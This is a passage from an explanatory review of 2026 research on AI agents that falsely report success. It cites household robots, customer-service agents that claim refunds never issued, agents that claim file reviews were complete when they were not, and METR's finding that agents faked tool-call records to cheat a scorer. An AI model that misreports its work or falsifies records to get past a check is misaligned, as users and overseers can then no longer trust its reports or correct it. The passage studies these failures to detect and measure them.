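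DeepSeek V3.1 recorded success in every run. On the swapping task, it had succeeded in only 75.5% of 306 runs, so about 75 of the recorded successes were false. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 Coder also recorded some false successes. Claude 4 Sonnet recorded none, but it had only 34 runs across both tasks and succeeded in all of them, so it had no failures to misreport.

The errors could persist after the run because the robot saved each result in a memory that it could search before later tasks, and the label "success" came from the model's own judgement. Shaji and colleagues suspect that wrongly labelled memories explain why extra memories slightly reduced Qwen3 Coder's success on the swapping task. They recommend an outside check before the robot stores a result.

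### How often agents wrongly report success

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, ran 20 models on 1,000 tasks in simulated homes to measure both false and missed success. The agents saw only camera images, received no message about whether an action had worked, and had to end each task with a report. Chen and colleagues scored the state of the home and the report separately.

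Claude Sonnet 4 gave false reports in 69.9% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 54.0%, compared with 24.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These include wrong answers about an object's state as well as false claims of success. InternVL3.5-38B more often failed to report a goal it had reached. It reached the goal in 399 runs, but in 201 of those it used up its steps without making a report, mostly by continuing to move around.

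Some tasks only required the agent to look at an object and report, for example, whether it was open or closed. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 90.4% of these, GPT-5.4 in 72.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45.6%. Poor skill at moving objects can't explain the failures, because these tasks didn't require moving any.

Telling agents when an object was out of reach or their path was blocked helped some of them finish more tasks, but it didn't reliably improve their reports. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but its rate of correctly reported success rose by less than one point. Instead, it ran out of steps more often.

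Office and customer-service agents make similar errors. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 customer-service runs by eight families of models. In 616 runs, the agent failed but claimed success, such as by saying it had issued a refund when the database contained none. These made up 36% of all failures and 6% of all runs. Personal-app agents that explicitly recorded whether they had succeeded claimed success in 76% of their failed runs. That figure comes from older models and leaves out runs with no such record.

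In the telecom part of the customer-service test, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system, only 3% of failures were false successes. In the airline and retail parts, where only the agent had control, the figure was above 40%. The customer's independent check may explain the lower rate, but Advani cautions that telecom was the only domain of this kind.

Having another language model read the record gave much weaker protection. Given one false success and one real one, the best judge would rate the false one as more suspicious only 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. The judges tended to trust confident closing messages. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached about 83% on tasks it hadn't seen in training.

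An agent can also be wrong about what it has done, whatever the state of the world. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review collections of files and used the logs to see which files each model had opened. Their standard was lenient, since one distinctive line from a file was enough for it to count as opened.

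The agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 409 of those runs, they explicitly claimed a complete review, and in 213 they didn't mention the gap. They admitted it in only 152. Claude Fable 5, one of the newer models tested, left 53 of its 100 reviews incomplete and claimed that 39 of those 53 were complete. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the faults planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to make thorough review demanding, so these rates don't carry over to agent work in general.

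*Empty Commitments* (2026) found false claims even in single replies. In 8.7% of replies, models without tools claimed an action that never happened. When models had a writable memory, 10.4% of replies said that a preference "has been saved" although the model had saved nothing. A BDI program would make a similar error if it reported a mental note that isn't in its belief base.

### Mistake, misreport or interference

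An agent that falsely reports success may have a mistaken belief, may be reporting something that contradicts its own reasoning, or may have interfered with the check on its work. In a BDI program, an engineer could distinguish these cases by comparing the belief base with the report and the log of actions, but a language-model agent often has no belief base to compare.

Some of the better evidence of mistaken belief comes from the household robot. Shaji and colleagues report that models sometimes refused to start a task because they judged it already finished. This resembles a Jason agent that finds `shut` in its belief base and skips the work. Advani also looked at the written reasoning of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which had the highest rate of false success in the customer-service tests. The model argued that the action should have worked, but didn't check whether it had. Its report of success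 therefore matched its written reasoning, though written reasoning can leave out what actually led to an answer.

To establish that an agent misreported what it believed, researchers would need to see it acknowledge the gap in its reasoning trace and then hide that gap in its report. Smyth and colleagues compare reports with logs and deliberately make no claim about intent. An agent might overlook the record of its own actions even when it has that record in front of it. It might also pass on a false claim from a helper agent, as the door robot did with the caretaker's message. Chen and colleagues found that in 65% to 88% of false success reports, the agent had made no progress. They point out that the agent might have misjudged the situation or used the report to end the task, and that their test can't distinguish between these explanations.

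How a model was trained doesn't settle the question either. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. The company then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded honest admissions of failure, but the GPT-5.6 models, released later, still gave misleading reports on 93.6% of the reviews they left incomplete. A model trained with graders that reward apparent success might believe its own report, or it might only have learned which reports earn a reward. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reports that early testers of OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 models also complained that the models ended tasks too soon, but gives no rates.

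Interference is easier to identify because it requires an action, which may leave traces. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into agents that broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected a scorer to read the records of their work and tried out ways to falsify those records. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 records contained clear evidence of fake tool calls, which a mistaken belief about the task wouldn't explain.

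The agents interfered with someone else's check. The fake records don't show that any agent tried to change the belief it used to decide when to stop, so even this isn't belief tampering as the five premises describe it.

A follow-up task could help distinguish mistaken beliefs from misreports. Suppose a robot wrongly reports that it has shut a door, and someone then asks it to carry a tray through the doorway. If the robot stops to open the door, it is acting on its report. If it drives straight ahead, it probably never believed the report. Researchers would have to keep the earlier report out of the language model's input text, or the model might act on the report only because it had read it.
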